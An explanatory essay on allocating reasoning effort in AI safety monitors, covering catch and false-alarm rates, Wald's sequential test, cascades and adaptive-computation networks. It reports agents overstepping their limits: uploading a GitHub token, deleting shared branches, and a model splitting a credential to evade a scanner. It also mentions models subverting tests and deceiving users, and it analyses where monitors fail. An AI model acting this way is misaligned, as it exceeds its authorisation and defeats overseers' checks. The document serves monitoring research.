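# Should AI safety monitors think longer about harder inputs?

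## Monitors, errors and reasoning effort

An AI safety monitor is a model or classifier that checks another AI system's inputs, reasoning, outputs or actions for harm. The system it checks is the monitored model, which technical papers often call the policy. AI companies run monitors partly because people try to misuse models, for example to carry out cyberattacks, and training a model to refuse such requests does not prevent all misuse. They also run monitors because an AI agent that runs commands and edits files for hours sometimes does things its user never authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an incident inside the company in which an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster.

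Monitoring uses compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that checking every interaction with a second, comparably capable language model could double the cost. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's internal monitoring at roughly 20% of the compute used to run the monitored models. An operator can spread monitoring compute evenly over all inputs, or use little on most and save the rest for hard ones. Which works better depends a good deal on what "hard" means and which mistakes the operator can tolerate.

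### What a monitor sees and does

Some monitors, such as the Gemini monitor that Kramár and colleagues describe, read only the prompt. A comparable monitor at Anthropic reads the prompt and the response together, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. A guard model is a monitor that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The one in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) takes the policy and the content as input and returns a verdict and its reasoning.

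Monitors for agents also have to check tool calls, which are the shell commands, web requests and file edits through which a model acts. The monitor in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because they can contain hostile text from web pages and files. Restoring both made the monitor perform worse on a test set of overeager actions. When the monitor saw only the tool calls, it missed fewer overeager actions than when it also saw the user's messages, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

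A monitor can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a language model reading these chains caught other models subverting tests in coding tasks and deceiving users. A monitor can instead read activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes its input. A small classifier trained on activations is called a probe. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe, which Kramár and colleagues put at less than a ten-thousandth of what a language-model monitor requires.

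Responses to an alarm vary just as much. Claude Code's monitor blocks the action and returns the reason to the agent, which then tries another approach. After three denials in a row, or twenty in one session, it stops the agent and hands over to a person. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a newer OpenAI monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. For the most serious alerts in its research clusters, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams, and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In the mildest case, a monitor may only log its verdict for later review.

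How much harm a monitor's mistake does depends on what its alarm triggers. A false alarm in Claude Code usually causes one retry, but one that pages three teams is far more disruptive, and people who get many of those stop taking them seriously.

### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and operating point

The catch rate is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags. It is also called recall or the true-positive rate. Some papers report the false-negative rate, the share of harmful cases that the monitor misses. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. Forgetting that the catch rate and the false-alarm rate have different denominators causes a lot of confusion about monitors.

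Most monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which it triggers an alarm. A guard model that answers in words also has a score. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that the model assigns to "Unsafe" as its next word. A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. The operating point is the chosen threshold together with the catch rate and false-alarm rate it produces.

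A monitor's catch rate depends on its threshold. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) varied only the threshold of an off-the-shelf guard model and measured its catch rate on 105 requests that the monitored model had answered. The rate rose from zero at the strictest setting to 68% at the loosest. Any monitor catches more by flagging more, as *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) notes, so a comparison between two monitors means little unless both run at the same false-alarm rate.

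Average accuracy can hide how few harmful cases a monitor catches when false alarms must be rare. Chegini and colleagues trained a guard model of 8 billion parameters to reason before giving its verdict and tested it on nine safety test sets. At the default threshold, its average accuracy was 80.6%. It caught 76.9% of the harmful cases and flagged 15.3% of the harmless ones. When the researchers tightened the threshold until the false-alarm rate was 1%, the catch rate fell to 13.8%. On HarmBench, one of the nine sets, it fell from 89% to zero.

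### When harm is rare

Fifteen false alarms per hundred harmless cases is obviously too many, but even one per hundred can be too many.

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. If it catches 90% of the harmful actions and has a 1% false-alarm rate, it flags 90 harmful actions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of these 10,089 alarms are real. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need about 840 hours to review them all.

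If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1% and the catch rate stays the same, the false alarms drop to about 1,000, one alarm in twelve is real, and the review takes about 91 hours. Improving the catch rate helps far less. A monitor that caught all 100 harmful actions at a 1% false-alarm rate would still raise 9,999 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real at a 90% catch rate, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in about 11,000 harmless actions. Claude Code's monitor had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees.

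The general formula appears in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026). If $p$ is the share of cases that are harmful, $t$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

The paper applies it to human auditors who looked for sabotage in records of AI research. They flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 clean ones. If 1% of assignments were sabotaged and the auditors flagged assignments at the same rates, 1.6% of the assignments they flagged would be sabotaged.

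Long sessions make false alarms more likely. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a false alarm if the monitor goes off at any step of a safe sequence, so each step adds another chance of one. With a 1% false-alarm rate per action and independent errors, 63% of harmless 100-action sessions would set off at least one alarm. At a 0.1% rate, about 10% would. Errors within a real session are surely correlated, so these figures are only a guide, but even a low false-alarm rate per action can make an agent unusable.

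An operator can always cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% by tightening the threshold, but the monitor will then miss more harm. To keep the same catch rate, the monitor has to separate harmful from harmless inputs better, and extra computation might help it do that. The operator could use the extra computation only on inputs that raise an alarm, since somebody has to sort those anyway. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) describes an attempt to automate the sorting. The method takes sessions that a monitor confidently passed as examples of safe behaviour and uses them to look for more safe sessions among the alarms. But the confidently passed sessions may not resemble the harmless ones that set off an alarm.

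### Reasoning effort

Reasoning effort is how much text a model generates to think before it gives its verdict. Developers now control it with a setting. Anthropic's *Effort* documents five levels, from low to max, and calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" (a token is a word or a piece of one). At a low level, the model still thinks about a hard enough problem, but less than it would at a higher level. At low and medium, it may skip thinking on simple inputs, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*. A monitor on one fixed setting therefore already varies its effort from input to input, so the distinction between equal and unequal effort is unclear even before an operator chooses between them.

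OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that higher effort lets this guard model weigh more factors and trace a case through several sections of the policy, which matters when rules interact. Low effort is for straightforward cases. Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model it recommends for classification, is more likely to skip a check in long agent prompts at the low setting. For the larger Claude Fable 5.2, most of the gain from extra effort comes by the high setting, which is two levels below the top in Anthropic's list.

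Besides using a longer chain of thought, an operator can examine an input more thoroughly in other ways. The operator can run the monitor several times and take a vote, which helps mainly when the errors differ from run to run. The operator can also pass the input to a larger model, or give the monitor more context, such as the full history of a session instead of one command. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists an "investigative agent" as a layer above a model-based reviewer.

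Thinking longer can make a monitor's verdict worse. Chegini and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning after each token and measured the probability of "unsafe" at that point. For one harmless message, the probability rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on, turning a correct verdict into a confident false alarm. A single example can't establish how often this happens.

### Suspicion, uncertainty and required computation

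"Think longer about harder inputs" can mean at least three things, because people call three different quantities difficulty.

Suspicion is how likely the monitor thinks it is that an input is harmful. Uncertainty is how close the monitor is to being undecided between harmful and harmless. Required computation is how much work a correct verdict takes. An input can score high on one without scoring high on the others, as these cases show (the ratings assume a quick check that sees only tool calls and user messages):

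| Input | Suspicion | Uncertainty | Required computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent sends the machine's environment variables, which often hold passwords, to an outside web address | High | Low | Little |
| A user says "clean up old branches" and the agent deletes branches on the shared server | Middling | High | Little |
| An agent splits a login token into two disguised fragments and joins them when the program runs | Low | Low | Much |

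The environment variables need no deliberation. As Anthropic observes, sending them to an outside address goes against the user's intent whatever prompted it.

The branches example comes from a real incident in Anthropic's log. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A one-line question to the user would settle what they meant, which ten thousand tokens of reasoning will not do. Cybersecurity requests pose the same problem, since Kramár and colleagues find that harmful prompts look very much like ordinary defensive work, and the text may not reveal who is asking. In both cases the uncertainty comes from missing information, so thinking longer mostly produces a longer description of it.

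The split-token example is also a real case. OpenAI reports that a scanner had blocked one of its models from using a credential, so the model split the credential up and rebuilt it at runtime, and the complete token never appeared as one string. Each step can look acceptable on its own, so a monitor has to put the pieces together and work out what the program will do. A quick check may give such an input a low score with no sign of doubt. However, the amount of computation needed depends on what the monitor can see. This model wrote openly, to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner, so the case would have been easy for a monitor that read those words.

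Suspicion and uncertainty are more closely related than the table suggests. If $s$ is the monitor's estimate of the probability that an input is harmful, uncertainty can be measured as $1 - |2s - 1|$, which is 0 when $s$ is 0 or 1 and reaches 1 when $s$ is one half. Below one half, uncertainty equals $2s$, so both measures rank those inputs in the same order. The rankings differ only above one half, where an input with $s = 0.98$ is near the top on suspicion but near the bottom on uncertainty. When harm is rare, most inputs score far below one half, and the practical disagreement is over what to do with the inputs that the monitor already rates as probably harmful.

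A quick check produces a suspicion score and an uncertainty score, but nobody can know in advance how much computation a correct verdict will require. A difficulty signal, the measurement used to decide how much effort an input gets, therefore has to rely on one of those scores as a stand-in for required computation. When the quick check is confidently wrong about a harmful input, both scores are low, so neither shows that the input needs more effort.

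### Three policies

An equal-effort policy runs the same monitor at the same setting on every input. This avoids errors in choosing which inputs to examine more closely, but the operator pays for careful reasoning about many harmless inputs, such as file listings.

Another policy is to spend more reasoning on inputs that look suspicious. In Claude Code's monitor, a fast yes-or-no filter checks each action that reaches the monitor, and only the actions it flags get a second check with written reasoning. Under this policy, even an input that looks clearly harmful gets the second check.

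The remaining policy is to spend more effort on uncertain inputs. The Gemini monitor of Kramár and colleagues sets two thresholds on a probe's score. The probe passes inputs that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one, and a language model reads only the inputs in between. The OpenAI guide similarly recommends calling the reasoning guard model only for ambiguous cases and adding a route to manual review.

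A fair comparison holds both the false-alarm rate and the total compute fixed. With a budget of 200 million tokens for the million actions, a monitor could spend 200 tokens on each. Alternatively, it could spend 100 tokens on each action and another 10,000 on each of the 1% that a difficulty signal selects. This halves the tokens spent on the other 99%, so it helps only if the extra tokens correct enough wrong verdicts among the 10,000 selected actions.

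## Theory of when a second look pays

Deciding when to stop checking is an old problem in statistics. Inspectors of military equipment in the Second World War had to choose how many rounds to fire before accepting or rejecting a design, and fixing the number in advance wasted ammunition when the early rounds were already conclusive. *Sequential Analysis*, an encyclopedia article, describes an earlier remedy in which inspectors took a second sample only if the first was inconclusive. Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) introduced a test in which the decision whether to take another observation is made after each one.

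### Wald's sequential test

Suppose an operator can run a cheap, noisy check on the same input again and again, and knows how often it comes up positive on harmful inputs and on harmless ones. After each check, the operator updates one number, the log likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(X_i \mid \text{harmful})}{P(X_i \mid \text{harmless})}$$

Here $X_i$ is the result of check $i$. A result that is more common among harmful inputs raises the total, and one that is more common among harmless inputs lowers it. The operator raises an alarm when the total reaches an upper limit, passes the input when it falls to a lower limit, and otherwise runs another check. If $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate the operator will accept and $\beta$ the acceptable share of missed harm, Wald's limits are

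$$\log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} \quad\text{and}\quad \log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* explains the upper limit with a short argument. If the test raises an alarm only when the results are at least $B$ times as likely for a harmful input as for a harmless one, harmful inputs must set off alarms at least $B$ times as often as harmless ones. The catch rate is $1-\beta$ and the false-alarm rate is $\alpha$, so setting $B = (1-\beta)/\alpha$ keeps false alarms at or below the target. The lower limit follows in the same way.

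Suppose a monitor targets 1% false alarms and 5% misses, and each check comes up positive on 70% of harmful inputs and 30% of harmless ones. Each positive adds $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ to the total and each negative subtracts the same amount, so the total depends only on the number of positives minus the number of negatives. Checking stops when the total reaches either limit, 4.55 or −2.99. The average number of checks is the average total at stopping divided by the average change per check. For a harmful input, the total rises by about 0.34 per check on average, so the monitor needs about 12 checks on average. For a harmless input, it needs about 9. A test that fixes the number of checks in advance needs about 21, by the normal approximation.

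These formulas ignore that checks come in whole numbers. In practice, the operator raises an alarm when positives lead by six and passes the input when negatives lead by four. This takes an average of 14 checks for a harmful input and 10 for a harmless one. The shortest fixed-length test that meets both targets takes 25. The sequential test also misses slightly fewer harmful inputs (3.4% versus 4.4%), and both tests have a false alarm rate of 0.6%.

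Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than this one, whether the input is harmful or harmless. It often needs at most half as many observations as a fixed-length test. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, extend the theory to checks made by language models, and suggest judging whether an agent's action is safe as one possible use. They show that the best fixed plan costs four times as much as the best sequential one when each answer is only slightly informative and the operator tolerates very few errors.

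The averages below show how the same whole-number test distributes its checks across inputs that range from plainly harmless to plainly harmful.

| How often a check on this input comes up positive | Average number of checks |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4 |
| 30% | 10 |
| 50% | 24 |
| 70% | 14 |
| 95% | 7 |

The test runs the most checks on inputs that stay undecided. An input that almost every check flags as harmful gets seven checks, fewer than an ordinary harmless one. The optimality proof does not cover the 50% row, because it assumes that every input behaves like one of the two types the operator specified. For inputs between the two types, the test can need more checks than a fixed-length test, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. The number of checks also varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 for a 50% input, so an operator would want to cap it.

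Compared with a fixed-length test, the sequential test saves a larger share of checks when harm is rare. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, only about 1.6% of this test's alarms are real. If the operator raises an alarm only when positives lead by eleven instead of six, the false-alarm rate drops to about 0.009%, and just over half the alarms are real. Harmful inputs then take 26 checks on average instead of 14, but harmless inputs still take 10, because hardly any get near the upper limit. The catch rate barely changes. A fixed-length test with those error rates would need about 41 checks on every input. If monitors could get independent checks like these, the case for unequal effort would be more or less settled.

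### The arithmetic of a cascade

Most operators don't have a check they can repeat indefinitely. They have a cheap monitor and a costly one, and they arrange them in a cascade: the cheap check sees everything and passes only some cases on to the costly check. If the checks cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per input and the operator escalates a share $p$ of inputs, the average cost per input is

$$c_1 + p\,c_2.$$

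The cascade uses less compute than running the second check on every input as long as $p$, the share of inputs escalated, is below $1 - c_1/c_2$. That threshold is 99% for the 100-token and 10,000-token checks in the earlier example. When harm is rare, nearly all escalated inputs are harmless, so $p$ is close to the first check's false-alarm rate, and that rate largely determines how much compute the cascade uses.

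Suppose a monitor raises an alarm only if a quick first check and a slower second check both flag the input. If the first check flags a share $t_1$ of harmful inputs and the second flags a share $t_2$ of the harmful inputs that reach it, the cascade's catch rate is $t_1 t_2$. This can't exceed $t_1$, because harmful inputs that pass the first check never reach the second. The operator won't learn of those misses without something like a random audit, a full check of randomly chosen inputs whatever their score.

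Despite this bound, a cascade can catch more harm than its first monitor alone at the same final false-alarm rate. The operator can make the first monitor much more sensitive because the second, which uses more compute, will remove most of the extra false alarms. Among the earlier million actions, 100 of them harmful, a first monitor with a 60% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 60 harmful actions and raises 9,999 false alarms. If at a looser threshold it catches 95% of harmful actions with a 20% false-alarm rate, and the second monitor then flags 90% of the harmful actions it receives and 5% of the harmless ones, the cascade catches about 86 harmful actions and still raises 9,999 false alarms.

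The extra catches require more compute because the operator now escalates 20% of actions instead of 1%, which raises the average from 200 tokens per action to 2,100. Whether the cascade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a single monitor would catch if it used 2,100 tokens on every action, which can't be determined by arithmetic. If the operator instead kept the first monitor at its strict setting and escalated only what it flagged, the second monitor could only remove flags, so the number of catches could never exceed 60.

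The classic design comes from face detection. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) scanned photographs through small windows. The test set had 507 faces and about 75 million windows, so almost all windows contained no face. A filter that compares brightness in two simple rectangular patterns (the eyes are darker than the cheeks and the bridge of the nose) could detect every face in a validation set while wrongly passing 40% of the other windows. That error rate is far too high for a face detector, but the filter works very well as a first check because it takes only about 60 processor instructions. The full detector had 38 stages and 6,061 features, but it computed only about 10 features per window on average because the first two stages rejected most windows.

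No stage in such a design has to be very selective, but each has to be extremely sensitive. In a 38-stage cascade where every stage keeps 99.8% of the faces and 70% of everything else, about 93% of the faces would survive, along with only about 100 of the 75 million other windows. The detector performed close to that in testing, finding 92.9% of faces with 95 false detections. If each stage kept 98% of the faces, fewer than half would survive. *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, a companion paper by Viola and Jones, points out that learning algorithms typically aim for low overall error rather than extremely high detection rates. A monitor tuned for accuracy is therefore a poor first stage, at least until the operator lowers its threshold.

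Viola and Jones's measurements also showed the bound on catch rate. They could raise detection by loosening the last stage only until it let everything through, and then they had to loosen or remove the stage before it. They also found that later stages get harder inputs, because earlier stages have already removed the easy non-faces. At a given detection rate, a later stage therefore lets through a larger share of the non-faces that reach it. For the same reason, an operator who measures a costly monitor on ordinary traffic will overestimate how well it does on escalated cases.

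Some cascades, such as the two-threshold Gemini monitor, let the first check raise alarms by itself. The two checks then don't have to agree, and the cascade can catch at most the share of harmful inputs that score above the lower threshold. Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of cases to the language model and got a lower weighted error than either the probe or the language model alone, though with wide error bars. A cascade can outperform its second check if the first check is more reliable on inputs to which it gives extreme scores.

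### When the gain exceeds the cost

The rule for escalation is easy to state: a second look pays when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the cost of looking. Let $s$ be the probability that an input is harmful, given the cheap check's score. Let a missed harm cost $M$, a false alarm $F$ and a second look $c_2$, and let the costly check have catch rate $t$ and false-alarm rate $f$ on inputs with that score. If the operator would otherwise pass the input, a second look pays when

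$$s\,t\,M - (1-s)\,f\,F > c_2.$$

The left side is the harm the costly check would catch, minus the false alarms it would add. If the operator would otherwise block the input, a second look pays when

$$(1-s)(1-f)\,F - s\,(1-t)\,M > c_2.$$

Here the gain comes from releasing harmless inputs, and the loss from releasing harmful ones by mistake.

Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as having to run a second look, and a false alarm is 10 times as bad. Suppose also that the second look catches 90% of harmful inputs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Without a second look, the operator should block any input with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. A second look is worthwhile when that chance is between 0.17% and 7.8%. An input with a 50% chance is as uncertain as possible by the measure given earlier, but it isn't worth a second look. Even after a safe result, the chance of harm would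 still be almost 10%, so the operator should block it either way.

So the relevant uncertainty is about what to do, and it peaks at the operator's own threshold, $F/(M+F)$, which may be far from one half. This threshold depends heavily on the cost of a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 500 instead of 10, perhaps because it pages several teams, a second look is worthwhile from 2.8% to 82%. The same monitor with the same scores should then escalate quite different inputs.

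When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the uncertain band covers low suspicion scores, and if harm is rare, few inputs score above it. Escalating everything suspicious then sends nearly the same inputs for a second look as escalating only the uncertain cases. The upper threshold saves a little compute by skipping the second look at inputs the operator would block anyway.

The same comparison works inside a single neural network. *Adaptive Neural Networks for Efficient Inference* (Bolukbasi, Wang and colleagues, 2017) trains small decision functions that sit between a network's layers. Each one learns to stop when the remaining computing time is greater than the extra error from answering now, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that converts error into time. Training uses labelled examples, but at run time the functions must estimate the gain from continuing based on what the network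 has computed so far, mostly the intermediate classifier's confidence.

A monitor has the same difficulty, because the rule depends on the values of $s$, $t$ and $f$ for the input at hand, and the operator has only estimates of them. If a quick check scores the disguised login token close to zero, the rule won't trigger a second look.

### When the cheap model's confidence is enough

In practice, most cascades escalate when the cheap model's confidence is low. For a monitor with two possible verdicts, low confidence and high uncertainty are the same thing. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, work out when this shortcut is as good as the ideal rule. They count every error as equally bad, and show that the ideal rule escalates an input $x$ when

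$$P(\text{costly model right} \mid x) - P(\text{cheap model right} \mid x) > c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of escalating. Confidence speaks only to the cheap model's chance of being right. It is enough if ranking inputs by that chance gives the same order as ranking them by the cheap model's advantage over the costly one. This holds, for example, when the costly model is equally reliable on every input, because the difference then depends on the cheap model alone.

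Using a small model's confidence to decide when to consult a larger one can fail when the larger model is a specialist. The researchers paired a small general image classifier with a larger network trained on all the dog pictures in a standard collection and a varying share of the other pictures. When the larger network had seen all the other pictures, the small model's confidence worked about as well as a rule that used both models' confidence. When it had seen only 4% or 2% of them, the small model's confidence kept sending it non-dog pictures, which it classified poorly. The rule that used both models' confidence did significantly better, but it requires running the larger network on every input, so it shows only how much room for improvement there is.

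Noisy labels cause a different failure. The researchers gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 classes out of 100. The small network had low confidence on those classes, so the confidence rule used its budget to escalate them, even though the larger network did no better. The rule also did worse when some classes were rare in the training data but common in the test data, because the larger network classified those classes more accurately and the small network's confidence didn't reflect this.

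Each failure has a likely counterpart in monitoring. A reasoning monitor may be much better than a quick one at applying policy rules that depend on one another, but no better at guessing why somebody wants a port scanner. The user's request that an agent "clean up old branches" is an example of noisy labels, because the quick check is unsure and the slow check has no more information. Attackers cause distribution shift by looking for inputs unlike those the developer used to tune the monitor.

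The proposed fix is a small extra network that takes the first model's output probabilities and predicts where the second, more compute-intensive model will help. It outperformed using the first model's confidence alone in all three settings. But it overfitted in one variant of the dog experiment, and it does no better than confidence when the second model's errors are hard to predict. Training it requires labelled cases on which both models have run, and operators of safety monitors have few labelled harmful cases. A two-class monitor also outputs only a single probability. An escalation rule that uses only that number can change which range of scores it escalates, but it can't distinguish two inputs with the same score without other information, such as the type of tool call or the probe's activations.

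### More thinking about the same input

Wald's savings depend on each check being a fresh observation, like another shell off the production line. A monitor that thinks for longer goes over the same input with the same weights, so if it misread the input the first time, it may well misread it again.

In the earlier test, which stops at a lead of six positives or four negatives, the false-alarm rate would rise from 0.6% to about 5.2% if the monitor systematically misunderstood 5% of harmless inputs. This assumes that it flags those inputs as harmful in 90% of checks and the rest in about 27%, which keeps the overall rate of positive checks on harmless inputs at 30%. Raising the alarm limit from six to eleven hardly helps, because the misread inputs cross that limit too. They also reach the original limit in seven or eight checks on average, so the errors look like clear-cut cases.

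According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Wald's bounds on the error rates hold even when the checks are dependent, provided that the operator accounts for the dependence when computing the likelihood ratio. The formulas for the average number of checks require independence. An operator who multiplies the ratios of dependent checks as if they were independent loses the error bounds as well.

Errors shared between language models are large enough to matter here. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave 1,000 items to nine language models. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, $k$ judges are worth about

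$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With the measured correlation of 0.39, nine judges come to 2.2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten open-weight judges, which makes them worth 3.5. Adding judges of the same kind can't raise the figure above $1/\rho$, which is about 2.6 for the nine-judge panel and 4.9 for the ten-judge one. Wald's test in the example needs an average of 14 independent checks on a harmful input. And these panels consisted of different models. Repeated runs of one model on one input presumably share more of their errors.

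Li and colleagues explicitly assume that each query is "a fresh experiment" whose result depends only on the chosen model and the truth. Their numerical test starts from the measured accuracy of 18 language models at judging solutions to mathematics problems. The simulation draws each answer at random according to those accuracies, so a simulated model has no tendency to repeat its mistake on a particular problem. For models that do repeat their mistakes, the simulated savings are at best an upper estimate.

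Repeated sampling is useful for finding out what a model would say on most runs. *ConSol* (2025) uses Wald's test for this, sampling a model's reasoning until one answer is clearly the most consistent. The method in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) is explicitly designed to stop when the current answer is either correct or one that the full sampling budget would not have corrected. This is a sensible way to save compute, since more samples would be wasted in both cases, but the method can stop with high confidence on a wrong answer. A monitor built this way would reach its most common answer to an input with little compute, and the operator would still have to find out how often such answers are right.

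Longer thinking can still be useful. The data processing inequality is a theorem that no computation on an input can increase the information the input carries about its label. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) points out that this holds only for an observer with unlimited computing power. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same information, but a person can classify only the plain text, so decryption makes the information usable. The disguised login token is a similar case.

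But the length of a monitor's reasoning doesn't measure how much information it adds. There is evidence that the reasoning often restates the monitor's first verdict, so ten thousand tokens of it aren't equivalent to a hundred separate checks of a hundred tokens each.

Wald's assumptions fit better when the second look adds new information. A monitor makes a further observation when it opens the script an agent is about to run, looks up who owns the receiving web address or asks the user what they meant. Its errors can still overlap with its earlier ones, because the same model interprets the results. Using a different model gives part of the same benefit. Viola and Jones tried a majority vote of three similarly trained face detectors, which raised the detection rate from 88.4% to 89.7% at 31 false detections and slightly lowered it at 167. They attributed the small gain to correlated errors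 and expected a larger one from more independent detectors.

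## Experiments on networks that stop computing early

A monitor that runs as a single neural network can also use more computation on some inputs than on others. An ordinary network performs the same number of steps on every input of a given size, so an obvious case takes as long as a puzzling one. From 2016, researchers built networks that stop sooner on some inputs, mainly to speed up image recognition and language tasks. Most of the early measurements of how much computation this saves, and how much accuracy it loses, come from these networks rather than from safety monitors.

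### Adaptive computation time

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with networks that read a sequence one item at a time and normally update an internal state once per item. Graves let the networks make several updates per item and added a halting unit, an extra output that produces a number between 0 and 1 after each update.

The network adds up the halting numbers and stops when the sum reaches 0.99. Each update gets a weight equal to its halting number, except the last, which gets the remainder $R$, the amount that makes the weights sum to exactly 1. The network's answer is the weighted average of the outputs from all the updates.

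Suppose the halting unit produces 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The running sum goes from 0.2 to 0.7 to 1.1, so the network stops after the third update. The weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the three outputs are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the network's answer is their weighted average, 0.59.

A network trained only for accuracy would keep going for as long as it could, because extra updates reduce errors. Graves therefore added a ponder cost to the training loss:

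$$\hat{L} = L + \tau \sum_t (N_t + R_t)$$

Here $L$ is the prediction error, $N_t$ is the number of updates on item $t$, $R_t$ is the remainder, and $\tau$ sets how heavily computation is penalized. The ponder cost in the example is 3.3. Because $N_t$ changes in whole steps, it provides no useful gradient, so training treats it as fixed and reduces $R_t$. The remainder shrinks as the earlier halting numbers grow, and eventually the running sum reaches 0.99 one update sooner.

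Graves tested this on a parity puzzle. The input was a list of 64 numbers, some of them 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and the network had to report whether the count of 1s was odd. Without extra updates, it was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With $\tau$ at 0.03 or below, the average error fell under 5%. In the more successful networks, the number of updates grew roughly in line with the number of non-zero entries, so they did more computation on harder inputs. However, the comparison network made only one update per input, so the drop in error is stronger evidence that more computation helps than that varying the amount between inputs helps.

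Other tasks gave mixed results. Networks learned to add numbers perfectly, and those that did the least computation used about one more update per digit. On sorting, the error fell from about 12% to 6%, but the best networks needed roughly nine times as much computation. On a logic task, some networks spent more than ten updates on the easiest inputs. Results also depended heavily on $\tau$, which Graves had to choose by trial.

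The most interesting result for monitoring comes from a network trained to predict the next character of Wikipedia. Extra updates barely changed its error, but it used more of them at spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops. It used no extra updates on random ID numbers, although its uncertainty stayed high throughout them because more computation can't help predict a random digit. The learned halting rule therefore tracked how much computation the text required better than uncertainty did. A monitor with such a rule would use extra computation on the disguised login token and not on the ambiguous request to "clean up old branches". The evidence is thin, though, because it consists of plots of short passages from one network. That network also had a correct answer to learn from at every character, while monitor developers have few labelled harmful cases.

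### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, changed what the halting number means. Their $\lambda_n$ is the probability of stopping at step $n$ if the network hasn't stopped already, so the probability of stopping at exactly step $n$ is

$$p_n = \lambda_n \prod_{j=1}^{n-1}(1-\lambda_j).$$

The halting numbers 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 now mean a 20% chance of stopping at the first step, 40% at the second and 16% at the third, with a 24% chance of continuing past the third. At run time the network stops at random according to these probabilities, and its answer is the prediction from the step where it stops, without averaging across steps. A monitor built this way could therefore give different verdicts on the same input from one run to the next.

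The training loss changed too:

$$L = \sum_n p_n\, \mathcal{L}(y, \hat{y}_n) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p_n \,\|\, p_G)$$

The first term scores each step's prediction $\hat{y}_n$ separately against the correct answer $y$ and weights the error by the probability of stopping at that step. The second term replaces the explicit penalty per step. It penalises the network when its stopping probabilities differ from a reference distribution $p_G$, whose average number of steps the researcher chooses.

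Scoring each step separately also prevents networks from running for many steps while incurring only a small penalty. Graves had tried a similar stopping probability with a penalty on the expected number of steps, but still averaged the outputs. The trained networks kept the expected number low by assigning most of the probability to the first step, yet they continued computing for many more. Their late outputs were so large that they dominated the average despite a tiny weight.

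Banino and colleagues trained PonderNet on parity puzzles with up to 48 non-zero entries and tested it on puzzles with 49 to 96. It was almost always right, while a network using Graves's method did no better than chance. PonderNet took about five steps on these harder puzzles, nearly twice as many as on familiar ones. On a set of 20 question-answering tasks, PonderNet and a comparable model using Graves's method both solved every task, but PonderNet took 1,658 steps and the other model took 10,161. A monitor would benefit from a stopping rule that still works on harder inputs, but the harder parity puzzles were just longer versions of the training puzzles, and new attacks can differ from old ones in other ways.

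### Early exit

Early exit lets a network answer from an intermediate layer once it is confident enough. The designer attaches small classifiers to some of the layers, and an input moves up through the network until one of them meets an exit rule. Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, used the entropy of the class probabilities $p_c$:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

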